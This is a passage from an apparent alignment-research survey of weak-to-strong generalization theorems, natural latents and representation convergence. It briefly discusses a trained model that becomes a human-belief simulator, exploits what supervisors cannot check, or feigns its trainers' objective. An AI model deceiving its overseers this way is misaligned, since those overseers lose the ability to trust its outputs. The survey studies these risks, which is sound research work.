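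Checking the result is harder without correct labels, because PGR requires them for training the ceiling model and scoring all three models. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for a simple class of students that even unlimited unlabeled data isn't always enough to determine whether weak labels help. They describe two worlds in which the supervisors and students give the same answers in both, but the same training reduces the error in one and increases it in the other. A limited number of correct labels can resolve the question, but people may not be able to supply any for the tasks that motivate the conjecture.

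The evidence on scale is mixed. For a given supervisor, larger students had a higher PGR on language questions and a lower one on chess. In the original experiments, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors. In the experiments with conflicting objectives, however, more of the damage occurred in the supervisor's blind spots as students became stronger. Nobody yet knows how to predict which trend a new task will follow.

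## When can weak-to-strong generalization be proved?

A theorem could show that a student will outperform its supervisor on a new task, if the theorem's premises hold there. Experiments can only show that it did so on the tasks tested. Since 2024, several groups have proved that a student trained only on weak labels outperforms its supervisor under stated conditions. The conditions differ, but each restricts how the supervisor's errors relate to what the student can learn. Some restriction is necessary because a student that copies every error fits the weak labels best.

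### The misfit theorem

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) study tasks where the answer is a number, such as a molecule's solubility. They measure the distance between two functions a and b by the average squared difference between their outputs, written ‖a − b‖². We can then picture each function as a point in space.

Let f be the true function, w the supervisor's function and V the set of functions the student can learn. The theorem has three premises:

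- V is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.
- V contains f, which is a form of realizability.
- Training finds s, the member of V closest to w.

The conclusion is that

‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖w − f‖² − ‖s − w‖².

The last term is the misfit, the student's disagreement with the weak labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

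The proof takes a small step from s toward f. For any t between 0 and 1, the function s + t(f − s) is a weighted average of s and f, so it belongs to V. It can't be closer to w than s is, which means that

‖s − w‖² ≤ ‖s − w‖² + 2t⟨s − w, f − s⟩ + t²‖f − s‖²,

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the average product of the outputs of a and b. Subtracting ‖s − w‖², dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves ⟨s − w, f − s⟩ ≥ 0. Geometrically, the triangle with corners w, s and f has an angle of at least 90 degrees at s. Now expand the supervisor's error:

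‖w − f‖² = ‖s − w‖² + ‖f − s‖² + 2⟨s − w, f − s⟩.

Dropping the final term, which is never negative, gives the theorem.

V is convex if training adjusts only a network's last linear layer, but usually not if it adjusts the whole network. Charikar and colleagues found that the relation between gain and misfit still held in synthetic tests with a non-convex V. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to other error measures, including the cross-entropy loss common in classification. It also weakens the convexity premise by letting the student be a weighted average of k strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

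Measuring the misfit doesn't require correct labels, but a large misfit is evidence that the student improved on its supervisor only if the premises hold. In one synthetic test, Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the supervisor had the better internal features. The misfit then matched how much worse the student was than its supervisor. The same reversal happened without a swap when they gave both models little data to learn features from, because the larger model learned worse features than the smaller one.

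On datasets of real molecules and texts, the gain tracked the misfit closely, but the bound was less reliable. On one molecule dataset, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was −0.89, although a squared error can't be negative, and the student's actual error was 1.39. The theorem for realistic conditions adds terms for limited data and for a truth that V doesn't quite contain, and these were evidently too large to ignore.

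### Errors the student can represent

For a linear student, Li and Cai give the gain exactly. They split every function into a part that the student can represent and a remainder that it can't. Training on weak labels removes the remainder of the supervisor's error, but the student inherits the other part in full. The student also misses any part of the truth that it can't represent. If a is the squared size of the supervisor's error outside the student's reach and ε is the squared size of the truth outside it, then

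gain = a − ε.

This formula shows how much the misfit theorem depends on realizability. If the truth lies slightly outside the student's class, most of the guaranteed gain can disappear. With a misfit of M, a is at least (√M − √ε)² when ε is no larger than M, so the gain is at least M − 2√(Mε). In the earlier example, where M is 0.10, the guaranteed gain falls from 0.10 to about 0.04 when ε is 0.01 and to zero when ε is 0.025.

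The two indistinguishable worlds that Li and Cai describe are an extreme case. Let u, z and v be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let the student use u and z but not v. The supervisor outputs 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z and the misfit is 1. If the truth is u/2 + v, the squared error is 3.25 for the supervisor and 4.25 for the student. If the truth is −u/2 − v, it is 11.25 for the supervisor and 8.25 for the student.

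Realizability also doesn't prevent the student from copying a blind spot. Suppose a supervisor scores programs for safety with a squared error of 0.30. Of this, 0.26 comes from errors that the student can't represent. The other 0.04 comes from one kind of security flaw, present in 4% of programs, which the supervisor always misses and the student's features can identify. The student's error falls to 0.04, but all of it is in programs with that flaw. A student that couldn't represent the flaw couldn't have learned to make an exception for it, so better features can make a blind spot easier to copy.

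### Expansion

A preference for treating similar inputs alike can stop a student from copying its teacher's errors, even when it could represent them. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for classification. They define a neighborhood of similar inputs around each input, such as the paraphrases of a sentence, and call a student robust at an input if it assigns the same label to the whole neighborhood. If a wrongly labelled input has many correctly labelled neighbors, a robust student can't copy the wrong label without contradicting the correct ones.

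Expansion is the condition that there are enough such neighbors. Among inputs with the same true label, it applies to any set of correctly labelled inputs that some student could robustly get right. If the set makes up a share p of the correctly labelled inputs, and p is above a minimum q, its neighbors must include more than a share cp of the wrongly labelled inputs. A larger c means that correct and incorrect labels are more thoroughly mixed.

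Let α be the supervisor's error rate on these inputs, d the student's rate of disagreement with the weak labels, and r the share of inputs where the student isn't robust. If d and r are small enough, then

student's error rate ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αr/(1 − 2α).

A small example shows why the arrangement of the supervisor's errors matters. It has 100 unsafe programs in ten groups of ten, where the programs in a group are all neighbors. The student always gives every program in a group the same label. In both of the following cases, the supervisor wrongly labels ten programs safe.

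| | Scattered errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Programs the supervisor gets wrong | One in each group | All ten in one group |
| Expansion | c can be as close to 1 as one likes | Fails for every c |
| Labels contradicted by calling every program unsafe | 10 | 10 |
| Fewest labels the student can contradict | 10 | 0 |
| Errors of the student that fits best | 0 | 10 |

If the errors are scattered, a student that calls a group safe to match one wrong label contradicts nine correct ones. The theorem then limits the student's error rate to about 5%, and the true rate is zero. If the errors are systematic, the student matches every label by calling the missed group safe. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because the correctly labelled programs have no wrongly labelled neighbors.

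The outcome would change if the student treated all unsafe programs as similar, whatever their flaw. Calling them all safe would contradict 90 labels, so the student would correct the whole missed group. Whether errors count as scattered depends on which programs the student treats as similar, which is part of its inductive bias.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a review by whether "incredible" or "horrible" occurred more often in it. A student that only counts words could reproduce this rule exactly, so they used a linear classifier trained on the features of a pretrained language model. On the negative reviews that the rule labelled, c was about 0.85, and the student's worst error rate over five runs was 4%, compared with 11% for the rule. On the positive reviews that it labelled, c was about 0.50, and the student's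 worst error rate was 35%, slightly above the rule's 33%. The theorem's bounds on the student's error, 5% and 37%, correctly distinguished the two cases.

However, this check needed the true labels, because expansion depends on which inputs the supervisor got wrong. It also used a heuristic search for the worst set, since an exact search is intractable.

Lang and colleagues also bound the student's errors on inputs that the supervisor declined to label, which resemble the inputs that people can't judge. This bound requires those inputs to have enough neighbors among the labelled ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) has a related premise, that some training examples contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. The supervisor labels these examples correctly using the easy pattern, and the student learns the hard one from them. For example, a supervisor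 who recognizes only obvious security flaws can still teach the student about a subtle one if it often occurs alongside an obvious one, but not if it always occurs alone.

### Students that fit every weak label

In benign overfitting, a model matches all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and still generalizes well to new inputs. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a model trained on a weak supervisor's labels can do this even when the supervisor is barely more accurate than random guessing.

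In one model of weak-to-strong generalization, the features follow a normal distribution and the sign of one feature determines the correct label. The weak supervisor and strong student are both linear classifiers that can use this feature, but it stands out more in the student's data. The supervisor learns from a few correct labels and puts most of its weight on irrelevant features. If its weighted sum has a correlation of 0.01 with the decisive feature, it is right about 50.3% of the time. The student chooses the smallest weights that match all the labels the supervisor produces, which favors prominent features. As the number of these labels grows under certain scalings, the student's accuracy rises from chance to nearly perfect. In some cases, the same student would do no better than chance if trained on the supervisor's few correct labels.

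*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue et al., 2025) derives a more general condition for benign overfitting. In this analysis, only the main directions of a model's features affect its answers to new inputs, so a student can memorize wrong labels using minor directions with little harm to those answers. According to Li and Cai, the work also provides measures that predict which pairs of models will do well. These measures don't require correct labels, but they rely on particular assumptions about the models' features.

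These accounts explain how a student can discard errors that come from noise. A supervisor that lacks the decisive feature altogether violates Wu and Sahai's premises. Xue and colleagues allow more general supervisors, but the student would still inherit an error that both it and the supervisor represent prominently.

### Choosing among concepts the student already has

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) is more pessimistic about training directly on weak labels. It treats a strong model as a mixture of concepts, or ways of responding. The supervisor demonstrates the right concept but executes it badly. In one experiment, the supervisor had to answer questions in a pirate's voice. It got the voice right but made factual errors, such as naming John Wayne as the star of a film that starred Paul Newman.

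They prove a lower bound on the error from fine-tuning that pulls the strong model toward the weak labels while holding it near its starting point. Let B be the squared bias of the weak labels, A that of the original strong model, and η the strength of the pull toward the starting point. The expected error is at least

(B + η²A)/(1 + η)².

If A and B are both 0.4, this is at least 0.2 for any η and any number of weak labels. The student might still beat its supervisor, but it can't reach the correct function.

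Their alternative is to put some weak examples in the strong model's prompt, have it answer other questions in the same way, and train on those answers. In their theory, the chance that the model infers the wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of examples. They tested this with Llama 2 as the supervisor and GPT-4o-mini as the student. On a set of factual questions, the student's answers scored 7.33 out of 10 for content, compared with 3.79 when an intermediate model passed the weak labels along. The student scored slightly lower for pirate style, at 7.99 compared with 8.42.

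The theorem requires that the supervisor's mistakes don't resemble any of the model's other concepts. Human supervision of a language model would probably violate this requirement, because the model also represents what people believe. Suppose the model has two concepts, "answer truthfully" and "answer as this person would", with initial odds of 9 to 1 in favor of truth. Each concept assigns probability 0.95 to its own answer and 0.05 to the opposite answer. Each example the person labels incorrectly then multiplies the odds in favor of the second concept by 19, while correctly labeled examples leave the odds unchanged. After two mistakes, the odds are about 40 to 1 in favor of imitating the person. More examples make the problem worse, because they include more mistakes.

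### Limits on what the student absorbs

Other theorems rely on limits in the training procedure. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes regularization, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. If the supervisor's penalty was too weak, it fitted noise in the labels it was trained on, and a student with a stronger penalty can compensate.

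*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* removes the student's advantages over the supervisor. In its basic model, both use linear regression with the same features, no penalty and no early stopping. The student can still outperform the supervisor if it trains on an intermediate number of weak labels. With too few, it learns too little of the true pattern, and with too many, it reproduces the supervisor's noise. For a standard type of data, the theorem gives the exact range of label counts that work, and in some cases this range splits into two separate intervals.

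In Wu and Sahai's result, by contrast, more weak labels help. Their student has better features than its supervisor, so additional labels strengthen the right pattern more than the errors. When the student in the *Active-Bottleneck* analysis is given more features, extra labels can help or hurt, depending on whether the number of features or the number of labels is the tighter limit. The paper cites a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding weak labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage. Choosing the number of labels based on a theorem for a different setting could therefore make the student worse.

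### Which premises can be checked?

| Result | Main premise | Checkable without correct labels? | Effect of a systematic blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit (Charikar and colleagues) | The student finds the closest function in a convex class that contains the truth | Convexity is; realizability isn't | Premise can hold, but the student copies errors it can represent |
| Expansion (Lang and colleagues) | Wrongly labelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbors, and the student is robust | Robustness is; expansion isn't | Violates the premise if the missed inputs mainly resemble one another |
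| Benign overfitting (Wu and Sahai) | Normally distributed features, with the decisive one available to both models | The distribution is; the decisive feature isn't | Violates the premise if the supervisor lacks that feature |
| Representations (Xue and colleagues) | The supervisor's errors lie mostly outside the main directions that the models share | The directions are; the location of the errors isn't | Violates the premise if both models represent the error prominently |
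| Transfer (Somerstep and colleagues) | The student has the right concept, and the errors resemble no other concept | No | Violates the premise if the student can model the supervisor's beliefs |
| Regularization (Moniri and Hassani) | The supervisor's penalty was too weak | The penalties are; whether they were too weak isn't | A stronger penalty need not remove it |
| Active bottleneck (*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism*) | Random noise in the supervisor's training labels, and a suitable number of weak labels | The number of labels is; the noise level isn't | Violates the premise if the noise depends on the input |

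In every row, the part that can't be checked without the right answers concerns the truth or the supervisor's errors. Experimenters can check it on tasks where they already have the answers. Applying the theorem to a task where nobody has them requires also assuming that the errors have the same structure there.

### Why the theorems do not cover intended behavior

The theorems justify only limited confidence. If someone trains a linear layer on a strong model's features, has good reason to think those features are sufficient for the task, and will use the result on inputs from the same source as the training data, the misfit estimates how much the average error will fall. The theorems also show that a student can be better than its labels.

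The misfit theorem doesn't guarantee that the student answers honestly rather than imitating human beliefs. The only fact its proof uses about the true function f is that V contains it, so the same inequality holds for every other function in V, which may include a human simulator h. Suppose V does contain h, the supervisor's squared distance is 0.30 from f and 0.12 from h, and the misfit is 0.10. The student's squared distance is then at most 0.20 from f and at most 0.02 from h. The student is more accurate than the supervisor, as the theorem guarantees, but it may be almost a perfect human simulator.

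An average over familiar inputs is also weak evidence about rare or new ones. Under a formula from Li and Cai, estimating the gain for a single supervisor to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 2,950 correct labels if the individual measurements have a spread of about 1. But if one program in 10,000 has a particular flaw, there is a 74% chance that none of those 2,950 randomly chosen programs has it. Even if one does, people who can't recognize the flaw will label that program as safe.

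## Why might different learners form the same concepts?

The theorems on weak supervision leave open whether a student learns what its supervisors meant or only what they believe. A more ambitious conjecture is that a capable learner will form many of the concepts people use, whoever trains it, because the structure of the world favors those concepts. If this is true, people could find the concepts "diamond" or "person" inside an AI system and give it instructions in those terms.

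The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a summary of something that leaves out most of the detail but keeps the information that helps predict other things. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict how it will move the rest of a machine. *The natural abstraction hypothesis implications and evidence* defines the hypothesis as the claim that some abstractions are natural, meaning that we should expect a wide variety of cognitive systems to converge on them.

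### What each part would support

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

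If abstractability holds, people could in principle define a concept from the statistics of the world, without labelled examples. Wentworth hoped to build an instrument, like a thermometer, that anyone could use to measure the abstractions in an environment. If human compatibility also holds, the measurements would be useful because they would include concepts people already use, such as "diamond", and not just quantities that nobody has a word for.

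If learners converge, an AI system would form the same summaries as other learners. *Convergence of abstractions* says that if the system's model of the world represented human values accurately enough, builders could surround the model with a simpler optimization process and point that process at the representation. The paper calls this far from sufficient for a safe superintelligence, and the approach depends on all three claims. If learners converged on summaries that people don't use, AI systems might share concepts with one another but not with us.

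The guarantee also depends on how many natural abstractions there are. The hypothesis could mean that each subject has one definitive set, or that it has a few useful sets. If there are a few, an AI system might represent both "the diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows the diamond", and people would still need a way to tell which was which.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, address a narrower question with a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a probabilistic model that explains the observations with a latent, a variable inferred rather than observed directly. The theorem gives conditions under which Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses.

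The theorem has two premises:

- Agreement: Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: in each agent's model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent Λ is known, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either part of the world is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

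The temperature of a gas is approximately natural. You can measure it from any sizable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about those of a distant one.

The theorem is that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. A natural latent is enough because Bob's latent then determines it. Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, in Bob's model as well as Alice's, because the two agents make the same predictions. A quantity that is independent of itself can't vary, so each value of Bob's latent fixes the value of Alice's.

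For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the agents have the same concept in different notation.

Real concepts satisfy these conditions only approximately. Mediation holds to within ε_med if X₁ and X₂ carry at most ε_med bits of information about each other once the latent is known. Redundancy holds to within ε_red if either part alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about the latent, written H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε_red. Then

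H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the error for Bob's latent and ε_red the error for Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, and *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, in two batches of 500. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. Each batch also gives a good estimate of the bias. For a bias near one half, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 0.022, so the two estimates are usually close. Wentworth and Lorell treat a die the same way, and recommend splitting the rolls into two large batches because the error bound gets worse as the number of separate observables grows.

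Alice might think about the coin's bias, while Bob thinks about the position of a weight hidden inside it. If they make the same predictions about the tosses, and the weight's position accounts for everything the batches of tosses have in common, then that position must approximately determine the bias.

How good the approximation is depends on what Alice wants to know. No batch of 500 tosses reveals the bias to ten decimal places, so the exact bias fails the redundancy condition. Alice could instead record only which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the bias. If all biases are initially equally likely, one batch reduces the uncertainty about the right tenth from 3.3 bits to about 0.44. But this record doesn't distinguish a bias of 0.41 from one of 0.49, so the batches still carry about 0.6 bits of information about each other, compared with 3.4 if Alice knows nothing about the bias.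 Smaller intervals would improve mediation but worsen redundancy.

*Calculating natural latents via resampling* uses a looser version of redundancy, which requires only that each part give about as much information about the latent as all the parts together. The exact bias falls short of this by half a bit. Larger batches don't reduce the shortfall, because doubling the data always sharpens the estimate by the same factor.

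The theorem can give a tighter guarantee for yes/no concepts. Wentworth and Lorell consider whether heads came up more often than tails in a batch of 1,000 flips. Knowing the results of another 1,000 flips of the same coin leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, nearly all of it from coins with a bias close to one half. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

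Some plausible summaries fail altogether. Knowing the exact total number of heads in both batches, for example, makes the batches dependent. If the total is 507 and the first batch has 260, the second must have 247. *natural latents the math* describes the same problem for the average frequencies of a die.

### When there is no natural latent

Two neighboring towns each have rain on half of all days, and their weather matches on three days out of four, so all four combinations of wet and dry occur. A natural latent would need f₁ and f₂ to agree on every combination that occurs, so both functions would have to be the same constant. A constant can't explain the correlation between the towns' weather, so no exact natural latent exists. *natural latents the math* gives the general rule that if no combination of observations has probability zero, an exact natural latent exists only when the observations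 are independent.

Alice and Bob can then agree on every prediction and still have concepts that don't translate. Alice believes in a weather front that covers the region on half of all days, and each town's weather independently matches the front with probability 0.854, so the towns match each other with probability 0.854² + 0.146² ≈ 0.75. Bob makes the same forecasts without the concept of a front. He treats the first town's weather as basic and expects the second town to match it three times out of four. But knowing the first town's weather leaves about 0.6 bits of uncertainty about whether Alice's front is present, and knowing the weather in both towns still leaves about 0.4 bits on average.

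The towns' weather has only about 0.19 bits of shared information, so a constant would count as an approximate natural latent with an error tolerance of 0.2 bits. A claim that a concept is approximately natural therefore needs a tolerance well below the amount of information the parts share.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the agents' predictions match exactly, whereas errors in mediation and redundancy weaken its conclusion only gradually. This agreement premise is a serious restriction, because people want to translate the concepts of systems that predict better than they do. But Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the two chosen parts of the world, so the premise is reasonable for chairs and trees, which people already predict well.

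It is less reasonable to assume that the AI system and people have the same expectations about the diamond in the vault. Their expectations differ when a thief tampers with the camera too cleverly for people to notice. Redundancy also fails, because people can't tell from anything they observe whether the diamond is gone.

A natural latent can even be the wrong concept. Let X₁ and X₂ be the answers of two people who watch the same footage and always agree. Their shared answer satisfies both conditions exactly, so it is a natural latent, but it records whether the diamond looks safe, not whether it is safe. Which variable is natural depends on which parts of the world one compares, and the theorem takes that choice as given. One reply, in the discussion of *natural latents the math*, is that causes act locally, so space and time mostly determine how to divide the world. This helps with lumps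 of gas, but people's reports are also events in space and time, so locality doesn't rule out choosing them as the parts to compare.

The theorem also doesn't limit how much computation is needed to extract information from a latent. Bob's latent might be an encrypted record of the first batch of tosses. This record determines the approximate bias, so the guarantee holds, but nobody could extract the bias without breaking the encryption. Similarly, an honest reporter could exist in principle but be longer than a simulator of human beliefs, as in the counterexamples by Christiano and colleagues.

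The theorem also does not predict that a learner will represent the natural latent separately. Bob may keep a complete record of everything he sees, which determines Alice's concept without singling it out. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited capacity to pass information along should tend to use the natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that explains what the parts have in common. This is a claim about inductive bias, which they offer as an intuition, not a proved result.

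Another objection is that everyday concepts may not be natural. For "human" to make individual people independent, it must account for everything that subgroups of people have in common, such as what children share with other children. The latent would then contain far more than anyone means by the word. Redundancy also seems too strict for statistical facts, since nobody can learn the average difference between two groups by meeting one member of each. But large samples can satisfy redundancy where individuals can't, as with the coin. The objection about subgroups is harder to answer. "Human" could be one component of a larger natural latent, but then the theorem guarantees only that the whole latent translates and doesn't identify the component.

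### Does the world single out one set?

*Abstractions are not Natural* rejects the hypothesis more broadly. It attributes nearly all convergence to similarities between the learners, and lists four things they would need to share:

- Senses: a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue".
- Surroundings: someone who has never encountered a laptop has no concept of one.
- Constraints: a system with unlimited memory can store a separate rule for every case and has no need to summarize.
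- Goals: a honeybee has a use for a concept of the dance that signals nectar, and most people don't.

Learners' goals can affect which concepts they form, as a small game illustrates. The board has 36 squares, each black or white, and a player can move a cursor and flip the color of the square under it. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores for a white rim around a black center. If both need short programs, the first should learn "top half" and "bottom half" and the second "rim" and "center", although they see the same board and have the same abilities. The essay argues that with enough conditions such as shared goals, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

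Wentworth accepts that learners need mostly the same environment but rejects the other conditions, at least for capable systems. People can't see radio waves, but they developed a concept of them once their science was good enough. He expects each environment to have a discrete set of natural abstractions, and weaker agents to use only some of them. A system could avoid using these abstractions, for example by simulating everything at the quantum level, but it would need an enormous amount of computation or data. Wentworth says one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to show that systems with different goals or constraints don't converge on the same abstractions.

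He adds the qualification that the goals and constraints must reward fairly general abilities and that the system must acquire them. This excludes the players of the board game, who need only one narrow skill. It also lets a defender explain away any failure by saying that a system without the expected concept wasn't general enough. The prediction therefore needs a measure of generality that doesn't depend on which concepts the system has.

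The game doesn't contradict the theorem about natural latents. Each round starts from a random arrangement, so the top half of the board carries no information about the bottom half, and the only natural latent is a constant. The concept "top half" is useful because of the scoring rule. The example shows that learners also use concepts that come from their goals, and the mathematics of natural latents doesn't cover those.

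### Convergence as in evolution

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, proposed in May 2026, is a weaker alternative. Under this hypothesis, different learners often arrive at the same abstractions through a process analogous to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both must swim fast and efficiently, though their ancestors were very different. The similarity also depends on both having a spine, since squid hunt in the same water without one and look very different.

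On this view, learners form the same concepts when they have similar data, face similar selection pressures, and have few good solutions to choose from. Some pressures, such as the pressure toward compact descriptions, apply to nearly every learner. Tracking an apple as one object with a position and a speed takes far less memory and computation than tracking its atoms, so aliens would probably have a concept of solid objects too. Other concepts could depend on the learner's size, senses, architecture or exposure to human writing.

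Image classifiers can agree with people only partly. They usually label a picture of an apple as people do, but changes that people barely notice can make them confidently label it "toaster". Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on each image at several resolutions at once and required consistent answers. Attacks on these classifiers changed images in ways that make sense to people. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, for example, an attack colored it green and added spikes. The classifiers' human-like concepts seem to have depended on a design choice as well as on the images.

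The two hypotheses make the same prediction about similar learners in ordinary conditions, so findings that different networks, or networks and brains, have similar representations can't distinguish between them. Wentworth and Lorell cite the fact that babies learn new words from a handful of examples as evidence that people identify most potential meanings before hearing the words. This can't distinguish between the hypotheses either, because babies have similar senses, brains and surroundings to the adults who teach them.

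The hypotheses make different predictions about what happens when conditions change. An abstraction that is natural in Wentworth's sense should survive changes in architecture and training, and it should still match the human concept when a powerful optimizer searches for plans that satisfy it. If the abstraction is merely convergent, the optimizer may find cases where it differs from the human concept. A plan to point an optimizer at a concept inside a model therefore needs the stronger hypothesis to be true, or evidence that the particular concept still matches the human one under that much optimization.

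### Are human values natural?

Wentworth distinguishes human values from their inputs, the things people care about. Two people can share the concept of liberty and disagree about how much of it to give up for safety. In a comment on *the natural abstraction hypothesis implications and evidence*, he put at least an 85% chance on the hypothesis being true and the inputs being natural abstractions. He is less certain that values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because they vary so much between cultures.

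A system that has the concept of liberty therefore still needs a way to weigh it. Like "top half" in the board game, such weights come from someone's goals. However, people are part of the world that AI systems predict. Training on human writing favors representing what people value, because that helps a model predict what they will write. The model may learn something closer to "what people call good" than to what they would endorse if they knew all the consequences, and the two can differ most where people are easiest to fool.

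The convergent abstraction hypothesis may explain why many human societies share moral concepts. If these concepts developed among social primates who cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated members, intelligent creatures with the social structure of ants might have different ones. Language models learn from human text, so they could acquire the human concepts even if there is no universal concept of goodness. Some people see the behavior of Claude Opus 3, an older Anthropic model, as a sign that training can find a general concept of good. The behavior is equally consistent with the model having learned only the human concept, in which case further reinforcement learning could make its concept diverge from ours.

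A system that represents human values accurately won't necessarily act on them. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence* notes that natural abstractions could make deception more likely, because a model has to understand its trainers' objective before it can pretend to share it.

### Which parts can be tested?

| Claim | Status | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A natural latent is a function of any latent that explains the same observations | Mathematical, with a proof | An error in the proof |
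| Most physical systems have small summaries | Empirical, once "small" has a number | Realistic simulations in which distant parts depend on a great many details |
| Those summaries are human concepts | Empirical, but needs a list of concepts fixed in advance | Everyday concepts that match no summary |
| A wide variety of learners use the same summaries | Too loose to refute | General-purpose learners that use different ones, if "general-purpose" had a definition |
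| Convergence depends on shared data and pressures | Too loose to refute | Convergence that survives a change in every condition, if someone listed the conditions |

*Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of the research, similarly separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that particular mathematics describes them. Either could be true without the other, since learners might converge on concepts that aren't natural latents or ignore natural latents that exist.

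A test of the convergence claim must specify the learners and the concept. For instance, experimenters could simulate a gas and train networks with five different architectures and several training goals to predict it. The claim might be that in every network whose predictions come within 1% of the best known accuracy, a linear probe can recover the temperature to within 1%. Temperature depends on the squares of the particles' speeds, so a linear probe couldn't compute it from the raw velocities, and success would mean that the network had done the nonlinear part of the calculation. A single network that predicted this accurately but from which the probe couldn't recover the temperature would refute this version of the claim. Passing the test would provide little evidence about concepts such as harm or consent, for which nobody can write down a formula to check the probe's answers against.

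## Do measured representations converge on human concepts?

Nobody can write down a formula for most human concepts, so researchers usually test for convergence indirectly. They give two networks the same inputs and measure how similar the resulting representations are. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers produces, which we can picture as a point in space. The two networks' spaces may have different numbers of dimensions and unrelated axes, so similarity measures compare how the points lie relative to one another, not their coordinates.

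### Measuring similarity

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap is a local measure. For each input, it takes the k closest inputs in each network's space and calculates what share of them the two networks have in common. The score is the average of these shares. Suppose that an image model and a language model each place five things on a line, and k is 2:

| Item | Position in image model | Two nearest | Position in language model | Two nearest | Shared |
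|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0 | Tomato, ball | 0 | Banana, tomato | 1 of 2 |
| Tomato | 1 | Apple, ball | 3 | Banana, apple | 1 of 2 |
| Red ball | 3 | Tomato, apple | 7 | Tomato, moon | 1 of 2 |
| Banana | 7 | Moon, ball | 1 | Apple, tomato | 0 of 2 |
| Crescent moon | 8 | Banana, ball | 12 | Ball, tomato | 1 of 2 |

The models share 4 of 10 neighbors, so the score is 0.4. This is below the average for two unrelated models, k/(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five items.

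Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure, because it compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Let K and L be tables that contain the inner product of every pair of points in the first and second network, after each network's average point has been moved to zero. Then

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. CKA is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. For points on a line, it equals the squared correlation between the positions, which is about 0.32 in the example. Random pairings would average 0.25, so the two models are slightly more alike than chance by this measure and slightly less alike by the other.

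The measures can also disagree when one network stretches long distances more than short ones but keeps their order. Every input then has the same nearest neighbors, but CKA can fall substantially.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) started the current debate. It proposes that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. This hypothesis resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis but concerns whole representations instead of particular summaries.

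Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that solved more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more a caption's nearest neighbors in that model overlapped with the matching image's nearest neighbors in the vision models. The highest overlap scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, although chance is about 0.01 for ten neighbors among 1,024 items. They left open whether the remaining gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

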